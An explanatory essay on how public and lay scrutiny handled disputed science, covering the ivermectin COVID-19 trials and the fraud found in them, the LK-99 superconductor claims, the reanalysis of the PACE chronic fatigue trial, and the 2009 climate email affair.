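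Andrew Hill of the University of Liverpool had led a favourable meta-analysis of the trials, published shortly before the fraud came to light. His team withdrew it and prepared a new version, as Retraction Watch's *Ivermectin meta-analysis to be retracted, revised, say authors* (2021) reported. In the revision, *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2022), the risk ratio for death was 0.08 in the suspect trial and 0.96 (margin of error 0.56 to 1.66) in the trials with a low risk of bias. Kory's team said that leaving out the Egyptian trial hardly changed their results, but *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* points out that they had also added three new studies and dropped another without declaring it.

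Lawrence, Brown and three other volunteers went on to check 26 trials of ivermectin. According to BBC's *Ivermectin*, they found signs of invented data in five and serious problems, such as wrong percentages, in another five. Trials that reported larger benefits were more likely to have such problems. Do Your Own Research's *Is Ivermectin Literature Particularly Fraudulent?*, written by a critic of the group, argues that perhaps a fifth of all medical trials are false, so ivermectin research is not unusual. If so, that is a reason to doubt favourable trials of other drugs as well, but it does not strengthen the evidence on ivermectin.

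Large randomised trials then tested ivermectin on people with COVID-19 who were not in hospital. *Effect of Early Treatment with Ivermectin among Patients with Covid-19* (2022) reports the TOGETHER trial in Brazil. Naggie's *Ivermectin for Treatment of Mild-to-Moderate COVID-19 in the Outpatient Setting* (2022) describes the American ACTIV-6 trial, and MIMS's *Ivermectin of no benefit in mild-to-moderate COVID-19* (2022) gives its main result. *Ivermectin for COVID-19 in adults in the community (PRINCIPLE)* (Hayward, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these trials, in Britain. In the table, a hazard ratio above 1 means that people on ivermectin recovered faster.

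| Trial | Ivermectin | Comparison group | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TOGETHER | 679 | 679 on placebo | 14.7% against 16.3% needed hospital or long emergency care (risk ratio 0.90, range 0.70 to 1.16) |
| ACTIV-6 | 817 | 774 on placebo | Recovery no faster (hazard ratio 1.07, range 0.96 to 1.17) |
| PRINCIPLE | 2,157 | 3,256 on usual care | Recovery two days sooner (hazard ratio 1.15, range 1.07 to 1.23), no difference in hospital admissions or deaths |

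Another American trial, COVID-OUT, tested three drugs in 1,323 overweight adults and found that ivermectin did not prevent severe illness, according to CIDRAP's *Trial*. *Pan-American Guidelines for the treatment of SARS-CoV-2/COVID-19* pooled TOGETHER, ACTIV-6 and an earlier trial, with 3,425 people in all. Death rates were the same with and without ivermectin. Hospital admissions were two percentage points lower with it, but that difference could be due to chance.

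Supporters' best evidence for ivermectin as a COVID-19 treatment is the PRINCIPLE trial, in which patients given the drug recovered about two days sooner. But participants knew whether they were taking ivermectin and reported their own recovery, so their expectations may explain some or all of the difference. The difference was also smaller than the threshold the team had set in advance for a worthwhile benefit. The placebo-controlled trials rule out anything like the reported 90% cut in deaths that made the drug famous, though not a small benefit.

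People had understandable reasons to believe in ivermectin. Many lived in countries without vaccines, the drug was cheap and fairly safe, and waiting for a proper trial meant doing without it while relatives fell ill. They could also see thousands of others who agreed with them, but this was poor evidence because most of those supporters relied on the same few studies. Referees did no better. They approved Hill's first meta-analysis without looking at the data behind the trials. Lawrence succeeded because the authors had shared a file, and he paid to download it and guessed the password.

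### LK-99

On 22 July 2023 a team from the Quantum Energy Research Centre, a small company in Seoul, posted two preprints about a grey-black material it called LK-99. The team claimed that LK-99 was a superconductor, which carries electricity without resistance, at temperatures up to 127°C and at ordinary pressure. Every known superconductor needs either severe cold or enormous pressure, so one that worked in everyday conditions could transform power lines, magnets and much else. The recipe was to heat compounds of lead, copper, phosphorus and sulphur in a furnace for a few days. A video showed a flake of the material partly levitating above a magnet.

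Hundreds of thousands of people followed the attempts to repeat this on social media. Andrew McCalip, an engineer at an American space company, posted each step of his own synthesis. In early August a group at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China released a video of its own tilting speck. Sinéad Griffin of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California posted a computer simulation showing that the material might have an arrangement of electrons common in some superconductors. Many readers took the simulation for confirmation, and she had to explain that it was not.

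On the prediction sites Manifold and Polymarket, prices for a successful replication rose to roughly even odds in those days, and shares in Korean companies connected with superconductors jumped. Most specialists remained doubtful. They had seen so many claims of room-temperature superconductors fail that they jokingly called them unidentified superconducting objects. Traders who started from that base rate would have needed much stronger evidence than a video to justify even odds.

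The videos were weaker evidence than their number suggested. Suppose 200 people follow the recipe, and ordinary magnetism makes a flake tilt for 5% of them. Ten people then have something to film, and if most of the other 190 post nothing, anyone scrolling through the results sees ten apparent successes and a few failures. The rising price was not independent confirmation, because traders saw the same videos and one another's prices, much as the students in Zurich saw one another's guesses.

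Laboratories settled the question within four weeks, as *Nature* described that August. The Korean team had reported that the material's resistance fell tenfold at 104.8°C. Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois, recognised the temperature because copper sulphide, an impurity the recipe produces, changes structure at about 104°C. Researchers at the Institute of Physics in Beijing then measured copper sulphide and found a similar sharp drop in resistance, and a Peking University group traced the half-levitation to ordinary magnetism. Finally, a team at the Max Planck Institute for Solid State Research in Stuttgart grew crystals without sulphur to avoid the impurity. The pure material was a transparent purple insulator with a resistance in the millions of ohms. Market prices had by then collapsed.

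Public enthusiasm probably sped up the testing of LK-99, since it gave laboratories a reason to drop other work. Journal review would have taken months, and the referees would have had the same numbers but no samples. The crowd's error also did little harm. Some people lost money on shares and some chemists lost part of their summer, but no patient took a treatment because of it. Once the Stuttgart crystals existed, nobody had much reason to defend LK-99, because few of the enthusiasts had a personal stake in it through their health or politics.

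### The PACE trial

Patients with chronic fatigue syndrome, also called myalgic encephalomyelitis or ME, have months or years of disabling exhaustion that often gets worse after effort. PACE, a British trial whose main results *The Lancet* published in 2011, randomly assigned 641 of them to four groups. All had specialist medical care, and three of the groups each had one additional treatment, which was cognitive behavioural therapy, graded exercise therapy or advice on pacing themselves. The cognitive behavioural therapy was a talking treatment meant to change thoughts and habits believed to prolong the illness. In graded exercise, patients increase their activity step by step.

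After a year, 59% of the patients who had cognitive behavioural therapy and 61% of those who had graded exercise had improved, compared with 45% of those who had medical care alone and 42% of those who had pacing. In 2013 the team reported that 22% of patients in each of the first two groups had recovered, compared with 7% of those who had medical care alone. Many doctors already recommended both treatments, and PACE became the main evidence for them.

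Patients objected from the start, and some of them knew the trial's documents very well. They noticed that the team had changed its definition of recovery. To join the trial, a patient had to score 65 or less out of 100 on a questionnaire about physical ability. The original plan required a score of at least 85 to count as recovered, but the 2013 paper required only 60. Someone could therefore join with 65, get worse, finish with 60 and still pass that part of the test. (A patient also had to meet other conditions, such as a lower fatigue score.)

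They also objected that the main results were patients' own ratings. Patients knew which treatment they were having, and therapists encouraged them to think about their symptoms differently, so they might have rated themselves higher without being able to do more. PRINCIPLE's two-day gain has the same weakness. Other measures in PACE gave little support to the ratings. Patients who had graded exercise could walk about 35 metres further in six minutes than those on medical care alone, but neither treatment improved fitness on a step test or reduced time lost from work.

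In 2014 Alem Matthees, an Australian patient, asked Queen Mary University of London for anonymised data from the PACE trial under British freedom of information law. The university refused, arguing among other things that people might identify participants and harass them or the researchers. When the Information Commissioner ordered the release, the university appealed, spending more than £200,000 on the case. In August 2016 a tribunal ruled for Matthees and called the university's account of activists' behaviour "grossly exaggerated". By then the journalist and academic David Tuller had published a long investigation of the trial on a virologist's blog, and dozens of scientists with no connection to the patients had signed open letters to *The Lancet*.

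Carolyn Wilshire, a psychologist in New Zealand, worked with Matthees and other patients to reanalyse the data. Under the trial's original definition of recovery, 7% of patients recovered with cognitive behavioural therapy, 4% with graded exercise and 3% with medical care alone, and these differences could be due to chance. When the trial's investigators applied their original definition of improvement, 20% and 21% of patients improved with the two treatments and 10% with medical care alone. The published rates were about 60% for each treatment and 45% for medical care alone.

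Both sides accept those numbers but disagree about what they mean. Michael Sharpe, Kimberley Goldsmith and Trudie Chalder replied for the trial team in 2019 that they had changed the definitions before analysing any results, with the approval of the trial's oversight committees, and that medicine has no agreed definition of recovery from this illness. They considered Wilshire's statistical corrections too strict. They also pointed out that their findings fitted those of other trials and that serious side effects had been rare in every group. The Health Research Authority, which oversees research ethics in England, looked into complaints about PACE in 2019 and raised no concerns about its conduct, and *The Lancet* stood by the paper.

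The critics have the better argument on recovery, since any reader can confirm that the threshold was wrongly set below the entry requirement. It is harder to say whether the treatments help at all. Roughly one extra patient in ten reported a substantial improvement, which may be a real benefit or the effect of encouragement. Reanalysing the data can't settle this, because every analysis starts from the same self-ratings. A new trial would have to rely on something like activity monitors worn for months.

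Official advice has moved towards the critics' position. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped recommending graded exercise and cognitive behavioural therapy in 2017. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommended both in 2007, but when it reviewed its advice it rated the evidence for them as low or very low in quality. Several members left the committee before the new advice was published, and NICE delayed publication for two months because medical colleges objected. In October 2021 it told doctors not to offer graded exercise, and to offer cognitive behavioural therapy only to help patients cope with symptoms. In 2023 dozens of specialists argued in a neurology journal that NICE had misjudged the evidence, and NICE defended its review in the same journal.

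These decisions don't settle the scientific question, because NICE considered patients' testimony as well as trials. In surveys run by patient groups, many respondents said that graded exercise had made them worse, while PACE found no such harm. Both sources have an obvious bias, since patients who feel harmed are more likely to answer a survey and the trial could not include anyone too ill to attend a clinic. Patients had the most to lose from a wrong verdict and had experience that referees lacked, but both they and the researchers, who had spent their careers on these treatments, had a strong interest in the outcome.

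### When the accusation is wrong

Sharpe, one of the PACE researchers, told Reuters in 2019 that he had given up research on the illness because of online abuse. The BBC reports that after Hill withdrew his support for ivermectin, he received vicious abuse from people who had welcomed his earlier review. Such abuse gives researchers a reason to avoid subjects on which a large group has strong feelings, though it does not show who was right about the science.

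In November 2009, shortly before a United Nations climate summit, someone copied more than a thousand emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in England and put them online. In a message from 1999, Phil Jones, later the unit's director, described using a "trick" to "hide the decline". Bloggers wrongly took this as an admission that global temperatures were falling and that Jones had concealed it.

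Thermometers showed temperatures rising. The "decline" was in the density of tree rings at some northern sites, which had followed temperature until about 1960 and then stopped. Jones had been preparing a graph of past temperatures for the cover of a report. He had joined thermometer readings to the tree-ring series for the later years, and by "trick" he meant a neat method.

In 2010 a parliamentary committee, a panel of scientists and a review led by Muir Russell, a former university head, examined the matter and found no dishonesty. Russell's review did find that the graph was misleading, because Jones had not made it clear there that he had joined two kinds of data, and that the unit had been unhelpful to people who asked for information. The bloggers had found a real but minor fault and turned it into a charge of fraud. Russell's team also tested whether the unit could have controlled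 the temperature record, as its accusers supposed. They downloaded public weather-station data, wrote their own program and reproduced the warming trend in about two days.

Anyone could have done the same before accusing Jones. After the accusations, he stepped aside for more than seven months, received death threats and told *The Sunday Times* that he had considered suicide. Someone can quote an email out of context in a few minutes, but three inquiries needed months to establish the context. A charge of dishonesty takes far longer to check than a complaint about a copied image, and the accused researcher suffers most of the harm in the meantime.
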